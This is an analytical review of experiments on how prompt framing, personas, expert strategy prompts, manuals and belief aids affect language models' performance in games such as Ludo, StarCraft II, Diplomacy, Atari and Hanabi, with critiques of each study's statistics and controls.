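In Ludo, each player races four pieces around a board by rolling a die. Landing on an opponent's piece sends it back to the start, unless that piece is on a safe square. *LUDOBENCH* compares the models' choices with those of a search program that looks two moves ahead and averages over the possible rolls. The program's choices serve as the optimum, but only an approximate one, since the program won just 59% of its games against a simple rule-based player.

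The experimenters told six models to play as a cautious, aggressive, greedy or unforgiving player, or gave them no persona. These instructions come close to strategy advice. Under the aggressive persona, for instance, attacking takes priority over protecting pieces or moving them towards home. The same prompt later includes an instruction to choose the best move to win, which can conflict with the persona.

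Some models did the opposite of what the persona suggests. The table shows two of them, with 40 positions for each kind of choice.

| Choice | Search program | Claude 3.5 Haiku: no persona → cautious | Qwen-Plus: no persona → aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures when it could move to safety | 98% | 66% → 88% | 42% → 15% |
| Finishes a piece when it could capture | 100% | 88% → 97% | 80% → 7% |
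| Moves a piece along its home path, with no capture available | 13% | 82% → 97% | 42% → 33% |

The cautious persona made Haiku capture more often when the alternative was safety. This went against the instruction but brought Haiku's choices closer to the search program's. In the third row, the same persona moved Haiku's choices further from the program's. The aggressive persona made Qwen-Plus capture instead of finishing a piece, as the instruction implies, but it also made the model capture less when the alternative was a safe square. Both changes moved Qwen-Plus further from the program's choices. A single score for "following the persona" or "playing well" would hide these differences.

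*LUDOBENCH* also tests whether a grudge affects play. Each of 40 positions appears twice, once with a note that an opponent captured one of the model's pieces earlier and once with a note that there was no earlier conflict. Qwen-Plus changed its move in 33% of the pairs, DeepSeek-Chat in 20%, and the other four models in 6% or fewer. Qwen-Plus made the retaliatory capture in 80% of positions with the grudge and 68% without it, a rise of 12 points, which means many of its changes were something other than a switch to retaliation.

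The models answered each version of a position only once. The temperature setting, which controls random variation in replies, was zero, but commercial models can still vary a little at zero. More importantly, the test had no third version with an irrelevant sentence in place of the grudge, so readers cannot tell how many of Qwen-Plus's changes came from the story and how many would have followed any change to the text.

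### Asking about reasonable or optimal play

Prompts can also vary the standard of play that a model is asked to assume. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the results of 121 new board games, most of them variants of tic-tac-toe, without playing them. The usual prompt told the model to assume that both players play "reasonably". In a further test with o1, o3 and GPT-5, the researchers changed this word to "optimally".

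For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, on a scale from −1 (the first player loses) to 1 (the first player wins). When the prompt said "reasonably", the models' predictions differed from these estimates by an average of 0.35 for o1, 0.27 for o3 and 0.15 for GPT-5. When it said "optimally", o3's predictions came about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's, while o1 and GPT-5 improved little. All three models' predictions moved further from those that people had made under the "reasonably" instruction.

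The question means something different with each word, so o3 was right to change its answers. Its earlier answers differed from perfect play largely because of how it interpreted "reasonably", and a ranking based on that prompt alone would have underrated its ability. Specifying optimal play in the prompt did not help o1 much, which suggests that it could not work out the perfect result. GPT-5 may have been assuming near-perfect play all along. Collins and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 has trouble predicting how less rational people would judge a game.

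The same method would help with games that models actually play. If a model scores badly when the prompt states the goal vaguely but well when it states the goal precisely, the first score partly reflects how the model interpreted the goal.

### Whether a model should react to the story

People also play differently when the story around a game changes, so a model that does the same may be behaving sensibly. This argument is strong when the story gives information about the other player. In Stag Hunt, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is likely to do so too, and a close friend may be a safer partner than a rival firm. In Ludo, the grudge note shows that an opponent has been willing to capture. A model that ignored such facts could lose games.

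The defence is harder to apply to Strategic Claim, where the three prompts are meant to describe the same game against the same opponent. It may still apply, because the opponent is a copy of the model given the same prompt, and the best bluff rate depends on how often that copy challenges. If the narrative makes GPT-4o-mini challenge more, bluffing less could be the right response. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compare bluff rates across the three prompts but not challenge thresholds, which would help show whether the narrative has this effect.

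If a model reacts sensibly to a prompt, its play should at least shift in the direction the wording suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead made extra captures under a cautious persona, though some of them were good moves, and Qwen-Plus tended to avoid captures when told to attack.

Even when a model reacts sensibly to a story, a bluffing or cooperation rate measured under that story may not hold under another. Someone who tested GPT-4o-mini only on the narrative version of Strategic Claim would have concluded that it rarely bluffs. If people also react to stories, a fair comparison between a model and human players requires giving both the same story.

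## Experiments that add expert strategy to the prompt

Knowledge injection, unlike rewording or reframing a game, is meant to teach a model something new about how to win, and the gains can be large. GPT-3.5 won nine of 12 games of StarCraft II with a detailed expert prompt, after winning none of 12 against the same opponent with a plainer prompt. A small model playing the board game Diplomacy went from three wins in ten games to nine after researchers rewrote its prompt to demand attacks.

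### StarCraft II in text form

In StarCraft II, players mine resources, build bases and train armies in real time, and try to destroy each other's bases. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. Professionals perform hundreds of actions a minute, far too many for a language model that takes several seconds to reply.

In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023) divided the work between the model and a set of scripts. In their environment, TextStarCraft II, the model decides what to build, which units to train, what to research, and when to scout, attack or retreat. The scripts determine where each building goes and which enemy each unit attacks. The model therefore has to plan and budget, but doesn't have to control individual units quickly, as human players do.

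The harness describes the game under six headings: resources, units, buildings, work in progress, visible enemies and research. In Ma and colleagues' own method, chain of summarization, the harness merges several moments of play into one summary. The model then chooses several actions at once, which wait in a queue while the game runs. The prompt's instructions are to assess the situation, infer both sides' strategies and then decide. It includes a few hints, such as a reminder to keep building Pylons (which raise the limit on how many units a player can have), but no plan. With this method, GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against the game's built-in opponent at level 5 of 10, and GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20.

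### What the expert prompt adds

*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also tests GPT-3.5 in TextStarCraft II, but with a new prompt. The model plays the Protoss, a race with powerful units that take many resources to build, against the Zerg, who rely on large numbers of units. The prompt offers two tactics, and the model has to name the one it is using in every reply.

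| | Zealot and Stalker tactic | Carrier tactic |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | Only in the first 8 minutes | Usually after 6 minutes, or against air or heavy units |
| Main army | Two kinds of ground unit | Carriers, which are large warships |
| Target at 2 minutes | A second base and two Gateways, which train ground units | The same |
| Later targets | Three Gateways upgraded to Warp Gates by 4 minutes, six by 8 minutes | Two Stargates, which build ships, by 6 minutes; six Stargates and six Carriers by 10 minutes |

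A priority rule then ties the number of bases to the number of workers. The model needs a second base above 16 workers, a third above 32 and a fourth above 48. A similar scale sets the number of buildings that collect gas, which advanced units require. The model needs none of these below 25 workers, three above 40 and seven above 60. If one of these buildings is missing, the model must order it and leave most of its other actions empty, so that cheaper purchases do not use up the money.

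When nothing has priority, the prompt prescribes one order for technology, one or two for the economy, two for the army and one for something else. It also requires the model to wait to attack until its army takes up at least 110 units of supply, the game's measure of population, and its total supply is at least 190 out of a maximum of 200.

The last part is an example of a game situation and a complete reply to it. The player is 1:59 into the game, with 21 workers and one base. The reply picks the Zealot and Stalker tactic, works through the rules, makes a second base the priority, and orders only that base and one more worker. The example treats two bases as enough for up to 35 workers, but the rule it illustrates calls for a third base above 32.

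### Results against the built-in opponents

Li and colleagues compared their prompt with chain of summarization, also with GPT-3.5:

| Built-in opponent | Chain of summarization | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (level 4) | 21 of 25 (84%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Harder (level 5) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| VeryHard (level 6) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Elite (level 7) | Not run | 3 of 12 (25%) |

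The paper's text gives gains of 16% and 25% for Harder and VeryHard, but its table lists these as the gains for Hard and Harder. The gain on VeryHard was 75 percentage points, too large to put down to luck even with so few games, but the gain on Harder could easily be chance.

Two later papers report that the older method won 8.3% of games on VeryHard, which equals one win in 12 rather than none. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

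The three wins against Elite were the first by a language model in this environment. The prompted model could sometimes win at that level, but without a baseline there, the wins do not show how much of its success came from the prompt. Elite is also a modest standard. Although it is the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) places it at about the bottom of the Gold league for human players, with VeryHard near the top of Silver.

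The new prompt had 3,723 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 45% more than the old prompt's 2,559. The replies stayed at about 650 tokens, so longer written reasoning does not explain the model's additional wins.

### Evidence that the model followed the tactic

Li and colleagues compared the tactic stated in each reply with the army the model built. In the VeryHard games, the replies gave the Zealot and Stalker tactic for the first four minutes. Between four and six minutes, they switched to the Carrier tactic, and the model built the structure that Carriers require. It began to train Carriers at eight minutes. The model followed the prompt's plan loosely, tending to switch tactics earlier than advised and starting its Carriers about two minutes behind schedule.

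With the older prompt, the model was still training mostly Zealots and Stalkers late in the game. The paper lists research for only one baseline game. In that game, the model had finished upgrades to air weapons and air armour by 16 minutes, although these do nothing for ground units such as Zealots and Stalkers. The expert prompt also produced a stronger economy, with 20% more minerals after five minutes and 40% more gas after eight.

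To test which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time and played three games against VeryHard with each version. Without the two tactics, the model collected plenty of gas but did not use it to build Carriers, even though the rest of the prompt still mentioned them. Without the priority rule, it collected too little gas to build Carriers. Both versions lost all three games. If the full prompt wins three games in four, an equally good version would lose three in a row only one time in 64, so both parts probably helped.

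The test of the priority rule is more informative because the reduced prompt kept all the expert's numbers for bases and gas buildings as ordinary advice but no longer required the model to stop spending on other things. However, Li and colleagues also changed the example reply to match. The new example orders a base, a Gateway and two soldiers at once, and the model may have copied that pattern.

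Li and colleagues found that the quality of play depended heavily on the example reply in the prompt, and that GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the example's analysis and conclusions instead of examining the current game. They reduced this copying by having the example state the game time, list the relevant figures and only then draw a conclusion. They did not test the prompt without an example, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tactics and how much from having a good reply to imitate.

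### Three rounds of aggressive instructions in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven powers compete for control of Europe, and the first to hold 18 supply centres wins. Players negotiate, then submit their orders at the same time. They can order an army or fleet to hold, move, or support another unit. A move against a defended place usually needs support to succeed.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including the negotiation. They noticed that many models, especially small ones, told their units to hold more than half the time. In August 2025 they reported the effect of three rounds of revision on Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters:

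| Prompt | What the revision added | Share of hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | An order of preference, with support for the model's own attacks at the top | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Stronger warnings, such as "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Slogans such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", a demand to list the centres it will capture, and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

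With Version 3 of the prompt, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. The researchers report that a different small model, Devstral-Small, won three of ten games as France with the original prompt and nine of ten with Version 3. It also captured nearly twice as many supply centres with Version 3.

Unlike the StarCraft II prompt, these instructions contain no plan. They name no province to attack or ally to seek, so the model still has to find its own targets. They mainly change the model's disposition. The slogan about holds is false, since a unit that stays put can save a centre from capture. It may have worked because the small models were so passive that an exaggerated push brought them closer to good play. The same words could make a model that already attacks often too aggressive, and some advice does lower scores.

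The result may also depend on the opponents. If the other six powers hold most of their units in place, attacks meet little organised resistance. Skilled human players would take centres that a player left undefended.

Encouragement was not the only change. Version 3 also taught the model more about support orders, and Mistral-Small's success rate with those orders rose by 18%. In separate tests, the researchers replayed a single turn many times with Devstral-Small in control of every power, and found three changes that made its orders succeed more often:

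- repeating the possible moves in a short list
- explaining support orders and giving 12 examples
- removing the record of earlier orders, which the model tended to imitate

The examples of support orders mostly improved ordinary moves, and support orders themselves hardly benefited. The best results came from all three changes together.

Format errors can also raise the hold rate. When a model gives no usable order even after a retry, the harness substitutes a hold, known as a *parser default*. Some of the original prompt's holds could therefore be failed attempts at other moves, and a prompt that produced more valid orders would lower the hold rate without making the model play more boldly.

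### Why the Diplomacy benchmark used plain prompts

Duffy and colleagues ranked models with the simpler of their prompts, even though another prompt led to far more wins. They wanted to avoid biasing the models' behaviour and to measure how well each one plays without strategy advice. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, with each game running until the game year 1925.

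The score is the years survived, up to 25, plus the number of supply centres held at the end, with a bonus for each year a win comes early. A model that survives to 1925 with 16 centres but does not win scores 41.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
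| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The larger models generally did better, and the scores correlate at 0.65 with the models' ratings in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies they prefer. The margins of error are too wide to rank the top six models, but those six clearly scored higher than the bottom five.

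A plain prompt is a reasonable choice for ranking models because it gives them all the same small amount of help. It does not show how the models would compare if they were all given good advice. Duffy and colleagues found that smaller models responded especially well to the improved prompts. The gap between o3 and Mistral-Small might therefore shrink if both used Version 3, but the researchers did not rank the models using that prompt.

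The plain prompt also contains advice. It tells each power to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, and adds that holds tend to be wasted. The models that held more than half the time did so despite this advice, so the benchmark partly measures how readily a model acts on a mild suggestion. Version 3 gives much the same advice more forcefully, and its success suggests that the small models needed emphasis and examples more than they needed information.

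### Manuals and demonstrations in Atari games

An expert can also supply a rulebook or a record of good play. In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of help in 23 Atari video games, including Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Their software read object positions, the score and the remaining lives from the game's memory and wrote them out as sentences. Three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3.1-8B, then chose every joystick action.

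The researchers held the model and the number of steps fixed and gave the models one of four kinds of prompt:

- The basic prompt contained a short description of the game, its goal, the current state and the available actions.
- The obscured prompt replaced telling nouns such as "ghost" or "paddle" with "item", to test how much the models relied on familiar words.
- The manual prompt added a summary of the game's manual, at most 300 tokens long.
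- The demonstration prompt added about 400 tokens from a game played by a trained agent of at least average human skill, with every tenth state and the action the agent took there.

Manuals and demonstrations helped more consistently than anything else the researchers tried, with average improvements of more than 100%. Asking the models to reason step by step or reflect on earlier games helped only in some cases.

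Even so, the models played very badly. They scored less than 10% of the human level in more than 90% of the combinations tested, and came close to the human level or slightly above it on only two tasks. A rise from 2% to 4% of the human score counts as a 100% improvement, so a few games with scores near zero can greatly raise the average improvement. The games also ran for only 1,000 steps each, although the benchmark allows 100,000.

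The contrast with StarCraft II is probably due in large part to what the model has to do itself. In TextStarCraft II, scripts place the buildings and fight the battles, so a good plan covers most of the decisions left to the model. In Pong, a manual can explain that the player must return the ball, but the model still has to work out where the ball is going and move the paddle in time. The models differed too, and GPT-3.5 may have been better at using written advice than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

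### StarCraft II agents in 2025 and 2026

Later StarCraft II agents still rely on human expertise, but they combine it with other methods. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the scripts that control individual units, so the model has to name the unit and target of each command. Their environment also covers all three races. One call to the model produces a plan in ordinary language, and another turns it into commands. Further checks send faulty plans or commands back for correction.

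The planning prompt contains expert rules. According to one, the enemy will launch a fierce attack at three minutes, and the player should start building an army by 2:30. A player could otherwise learn this about a specific opponent only by scouting or from earlier games. The harness adds other rules only when they apply. For example, it detects that supply is low, selects the remedy, and adds an order to build a Pylon, with low supply given as the reason.

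Models do not always follow such advice. In one example from Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 has three units of spare supply. The rules allow a new Pylon when fewer than seven remain, and another instruction is to build one immediately. The model mentions the limit of seven but concludes that a Pylon is "not urgent yet" and does not order one. It then breaks another rule by ordering two soldiers that together cost 225 minerals when it has only 175. The checking step is meant to catch such errors.

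As Protoss against Zerg, this system won 17 of 20 games with Qwen2.5-7B against the opponent that Shen and colleagues call VeryHard. After they trained the model further on successful games, it won 19 of 20. In matches between players of the same race, averaged over all three races, the win rate was lower, at 55% before the further training and 73% after it. When the researchers removed both the planner and the checks, the win rate without further training fell from 55% to 1.7%. That test removed whole components, so it does not show how much the expert rules contributed.

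These results are hard to compare with earlier ones because the papers name the difficulty levels differently. Shen and colleagues call level 7 VeryHard and describe it as one of the two highest levels without cheating, while Wu and Hu call level 7 Elite and level 6 VeryHard. If the numbers refer to the same settings, the newer system beat a stronger opponent than its label suggests, and the paper's comparison with the older method uses results from different levels.

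Wu and Hu's agent, EpicStar, uses saved examples of good play instead of written advice. To collect them, Wu and Hu had a rule-based bot play the built-in opponents and saved 4,592 moments from five of its wins. During a new game, EpicStar looks up the saved moments most similar to the current one and reuses their actions, while the language model occasionally proposes its own. Wu and Hu posted the paper in August 2026, but the work comes from a 2025 workshop and uses models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

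EpicStar's best win rates were 75% at level 5, with GPT-4 Turbo, and 30% at level 6, with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-3.5, it won 15% of its games at level 6, far below the 75% that Li, Lu and colleagues report for the same model with the expert prompt. But the conditions differed, because Wu and Hu used newer maps, tested five styles of opponent and removed some of the automatic routines behind the attack and defend actions. Against opponents that attack early, EpicStar won one game in eight at level 6.

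These agents still play far worse than DeepMind's AlphaStar, which was trained specifically for StarCraft II and reached Grandmaster level in 2019. All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier.

### Better reasoning or a human's plan

When a model's score rises after an expert rewrites the prompt, the model may be reasoning better about the game or it may be carrying out the expert's plan, and the win rate does not distinguish between the two.

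The StarCraft II expert prompt leaves few strategic decisions open. It sets the tactic largely by the clock, the number of bases by the number of workers, and the time to attack by two supply figures. A short program could apply most of these rules, but Li, Lu and colleagues did not test one for comparison. DeepSeek-V3's missed Pylon shows that a model can fail to follow a long set of instructions over a whole game, but following them is a different ability from working out a strategy.

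One of Wu and Hu's tests comes closer to separating the two. They switched off the step in which the language model proposes actions, which in their published algorithm is the only point where the agent consults the model during play. The agent was then essentially replaying moves from the bot's wins. The model in the full version was GPT-4o mini, and each version played 40 games per level:

| Opponent | Saved moves only | Saved moves plus the model's proposals |
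|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Level 6 | 17.5% | 30.0% |

At level 5, the saved moves alone did as well as GPT-4 Turbo did with chain of summarization. The model's own proposals may have helped, particularly at level 6, but with 40 games in each cell, both differences could be due to chance.

The model deserves more credit in Diplomacy, because the prompt only instructed it to attack and the model had to choose where. The success rate of its moves also rose with each revision, so it was not just attacking more often. But the revisions included examples of valid orders, and better-formed orders would raise the success rate even if the model's judgement stayed the same.

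A more direct test would give the model a plan that stops working. Li, Lu and colleagues tested their prompt only in games of Protoss against Zerg, and one of its tactics was designed with Zerg units in mind. An experimenter could keep the same prompt but change the enemy's race, or tell the model to build Carriers against an opponent that is ready for them. A model that reasons about the game should respond to losing its Carriers by switching to something else, rather than only following the plan and building more.

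## Experiments showing that the same advice helps some models and harms others

Advice that helps one model can make another play worse. The clearest evidence comes from *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on the cooperative card game Hanabi. One detailed prompt raised the scores of most reasoning models and lowered those of nearly all the others.

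### Hanabi and the three prompts

In Hanabi, two to five players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight tokens and points out every card of one colour or number in another player's hand. Discarding a card returns a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25.

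Copies of the same model filled every seat. Each model played 40 games with each of the two main prompts, ten for each number of players, and a team that lost its third life kept the points it had. The researchers named their prompts after Sherlock Holmes characters:

- *Watson* gives the current state: the visible hands, the piles, the discards, the hints each player has received and the legal moves. It does not explain the rules. Its only advice is a short order of priority, with safe plays first, then useful hints, then safe discards.
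- *Sherlock* explains the rules and lists every colour and number that each card could still be, as computed by the game engine. If a red hint picks out only a player's second card, Watson records that this card is red, while Sherlock also rules out red for the player's other cards. Sherlock adds strategy advice, such as protecting the fives (there is only one in each colour), and a step-by-step routine for calculating what each unseen card is likely to be.
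- *Mycroft* keeps Sherlock's rules, advice and probability routine but removes the computed lists. The model writes down its own deductions each turn and gets them back on its next turn.

### Gains and losses from Watson to Sherlock

| Model | Type | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini | Reasoning | +2.7 (average of the two) |
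| o4-mini | Reasoning | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 family | Non-reasoning | −2.4 |
| Grok-3 | Non-reasoning | −3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | −4.1 |

Eight of the nine non-reasoning models scored lower with Sherlock. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more losses out of nine would happen about 2% of the time. The reasoning models nearly always gained, although o4-mini did slightly worse in games with four or five players.

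This can distort comparisons between models. Grok-3-mini gained about 2.5 points with Sherlock and Grok-3 lost 3.9, so the gap between them was more than six points wider than with Watson. o3 scored highest in two-, three- and four-player games with Watson, but Grok-3-mini scored highest in three- and four-player games with Sherlock. Each average comes from only ten games, so this change in ranking could be due to chance.

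Mistral Medium 3 was the only non-reasoning model that improved. With Watson, it usually lost all its lives after only 20 to 25 turns. Ramesh and colleagues think that it knew little about Hanabi and needed the explanation. Its starting score was also so low that it could not have fallen much further.

Most of the other non-reasoning models played far fewer turns with Sherlock, which suggests they ran out of lives sooner. According to the researchers, these models generally handled simple, rigid instructions such as "always play the safe move" but often became confused when they had to calculate probabilities.

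### Other differences between Watson and Sherlock

Sherlock adds rules, computed deductions, strategy advice and a routine for calculating probabilities together, so the change in score does not show which of them mattered. The researchers tried to separate some of these parts by having Grok-3-mini play the same five-player deal ten times with each prompt. They used the prompt from SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark, which has the rules, the deductions and a reasoning guide but not the probability routine.

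| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench without the deductions | 15.4 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

Removing the computed deductions raised the score from 14.5 to 15.4. The researchers infer that the model had not been using them well, and they added the probability routine to Sherlock to encourage it to do so. But the evidence is weak. With ten games per prompt, chance could plausibly explain a 0.9-point gap unless the standard deviation of the scores was below about one point. Watson's average also includes one early collapse, without which it would be 13.2.

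The researchers did not repeat this test on a model that Sherlock harmed, so the test provides some evidence about why Grok-3-mini improved but none about why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse.

More computation could replace some of the advice. When Grok-3-mini proposed five moves each turn and picked the best, its Watson score rose by an average of 1.5 points, while its Sherlock score rose by only 0.1.

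The parts of the answer also come in a different order under the two prompts. With Watson, the model explains its reasoning, rates every legal move, and then chooses, while with Sherlock it rates the moves before explaining anything. The order should matter little for a reasoning model, but with Sherlock a non-reasoning model has to rate the moves without having reasoned about them. This difference alone could produce the pattern in the results.

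One published example fits this explanation. A non-reasoning model had two lives left and information identifying one of its cards as the yellow 5, while the yellow pile had reached only 2. On a scale from −1 to 1, it rated playing the 5 at 0.9. It then wrote that the next yellow card should be a 3 but that playing a higher one "might be safe", and played the 5. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this move to a conflict with the instruction to save critical cards such as fives, but that instruction is a reason not to play the 5 too early. A simpler explanation is that the model first gave the move its highest rating and then wrote a justification for it. The researchers expect that asking for the reasoning first would bring such models back to about their Watson scores, but they do not report a test of this.

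### Models that keep their own notes

The researchers tested Mycroft on four strong reasoning models. All four scored lower than with Sherlock: o3 by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini by about 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 3.7. With Mycroft, o4-mini averaged 11.3, roughly three points lower than with Watson, even though Mycroft contains much more advice. The comparison with Watson is not entirely fair, because Watson also includes the hints the other players have received, while with Mycroft the model has to remember them.

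Poor note-taking probably explains much of the drop. In one game, o4-mini correctly noted that two of its cards could not be 2s. On its next turn, after a hint that both were red, it recorded the colour but listed 2 as possible again. To measure such errors, the researchers had o4-mini rate the notes against the engine's deductions on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok-3-mini averaged 0.46 and o4-mini 0.25. These ratings are only a rough guide, because o4-mini was also one of the models being rated.

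Newer models do not always benefit from their own notes either. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a text-based strategy game in which each side gathers resources and builds an army. Before the main tournament, they looked for each model's best settings. Keeping notes between turns was the better setting for only three models, whereas the highest level of reasoning was best for 14.

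### Strategy notes and model size

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, June 2025) tested how the effect of advice depends on a model's size. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each played six games against the 32-billion-parameter model. The games came from TextArena, a collection of text-based games, and included checkers, poker and Stratego. The models played with and without a written summary of the rules and strategy.

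The summary lowered the smallest model's win rate in all six games. The harm was smaller for larger models, and the two largest did better with the summary in most games. The 32-billion-parameter model had written the summaries, so it benefited from having its own knowledge stated in the prompt.

Each win rate comes from only 20 matches, so a difference of less than 30 percentage points between two rates near 50% could easily be chance. The fact that the smallest model did worse in all six games is stronger evidence, because that would happen only one time in 64 if the summary made no difference.

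Adding records of the smallest model's own earlier games to its prompt also seemed to hurt its play, as strategy advice did. Its win rate fell from 30% to 11% in checkers and from 45% to 20% in Stratego.

On logic puzzles and planning tasks, Hu and colleagues found that smaller models tended to gain the most from hints. On one set of logic puzzles, hints raised accuracy from 36% to 42% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 57% for a 72-billion-parameter model. This test left out the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so its results are consistent with the game results. Very small models may be unable to use the advice, and very large ones may not need it.

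### Aids that models follow, ignore or override

A *belief graph* is a structured record of what each player knows, including what players know about one another's knowledge. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, April 2026) reported more than 3,000 trials of such graphs in Hanabi. Most trials tested a single decision instead of a whole game.

In the most revealing decision, a teammate's hint seems to mean that the model should play a green card. But the card is probably a 3 and the green pile has reached only 1, so the model should wait for the green 2. The table shows how often three models chose correctly.

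| Graph in the prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | About 20% | 100% |
| None | 10% | About 20% | 60% |
| Wrong | 4% | About 20% | 40% |

With the correct graph, the weaker Gemini model did much better than the stronger one. The stronger model was tested in only about five trials per version, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

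The correct graph may have revealed the answer, since its summary includes "Do not play card 3". The weaker Gemini model may have followed this instruction without understanding the position. It also failed almost every time with the wrong graph, and in one reply it gave that graph as its only reason for playing the green card.

The study includes a partial control for obedience. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a shortlist of three moves and required it to choose one. The model was right every time when a planning program had ranked the moves using the belief graph, but it never solved the trap when the shortlist was random and came without reasons. So a shortlist by itself does not help. However, a model that just took the program's top move would also have been right every time, and a random shortlist may not contain the right move. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the control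 does not rule out obedience. A better control would use the same graph without the sentence about card 3, or the sentence without the graph.

The evidence that a wrong graph does harm is also weaker than the paper claims. The paper reports a significant drop for Llama, from 60% with no graph to 40% with a misleading one. But in its statistical summary, p = 0.011 is the result for the comparison between the correct and misleading graphs. With ten trials per condition, a difference at least as large as the one between 60% and 40% would arise by chance about two times in three.

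In a different test, correct advice seems to have seriously harmed Llama's play. Llama saw the ranked shortlist, with waiting at the top, but was free to ignore it. It did so in 90% of 20 trials and was right in only 10%. Llama was right every time when it had no shortlist or had to choose from it. The two Gemini models saw the same optional shortlist and were right in 95% and 100% of trials. One sample reply from Llama mentioned the recommendation but described a green hint as a direct signal to play the card. Many Hanabi players use hints that way, so the model may have followed a convention learned in training instead of the advice.

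### Shared conventions in full games

Sun and colleagues also tested prompts in full games, using Llama and Gemini Flash. Their best prompt gave all players the same *conventions*, or agreements about what a hint means. Teams with these conventions averaged 6.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the baseline.

The conventions account for only part of that gain. The baseline prompt included a transcript of the game so far, which the conventions prompt left out. Removing the transcript alone raised the average to 4.2, so the conventions added about 2.2 points. That estimate is based on five games, and a related version that also tracked what partners knew averaged only 3.9 over 12 games.

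All these scores are very low, but reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally scored above 13 in the study by Ramesh and colleagues. Differences between harnesses can matter more than the advice under test. Published Hanabi scores for DeepSeek R1 conflict in a similar way.

### Specific plans and facts for newer models

*TextCraft*, by Artiles and colleagues, tested whether advice could help Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished last in the paper's tournament and lost all ten of its games against Claude Sonnet 5. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote short handbooks for Haiku, one based only on the rules and others that drew on Haiku's practice games against scripted bots.

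Haiku still won none of its games against Sonnet with the rules-only handbook, but it won 50% with the handbooks based on experience. The rules-only handbook covered every part of the game but left much to Haiku's judgement, with advice such as expanding "only when rich and secure". The experience-based handbooks all gave the same plan: train six to eight workers, build a barracks at about turn 20, and form an army around one type of soldier. The paper concludes that weaker models do better with a specific plan than with general advice that they have to know when to apply.

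None of the handbooks helped Haiku beat Claude Opus 5, which adapts to its opponent. Most of Haiku's tournament games involved frequent failed orders and a late army, so the handbooks may have corrected basic mistakes as well as improving strategy. Each handbook came from one model's own games, so the experiment does not show whether a handbook would help a different model. The same question arises with automatically optimised prompts.

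Some information seems to help weak and strong models alike. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested models on newly generated betting games. In one experiment, the models played against fixed programs, and some prompts described the program's strategy. This description improved the models' results by about 0.7 chips per game, and the researchers found no evidence that strong and weak models benefited differently. A fact about the opponent may be easier to use than a long set of instructions, because the model does not have to change how it reasons.

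### Which explanations the evidence supports

Prompt length alone cannot explain the losses. The Sherlock prompt uses roughly 2,300 to 2,800 tokens per turn, while the StarCraft II expert prompt that helped GPT-3.5 used 3,723. Model size does not fully explain the losses either. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on o3's ratings of Hanabi moves, its score with Sherlock rose from 4.8 to 12.3, which was 4.2 points higher than GPT-4.1, the best of the non-reasoning models they had not trained.

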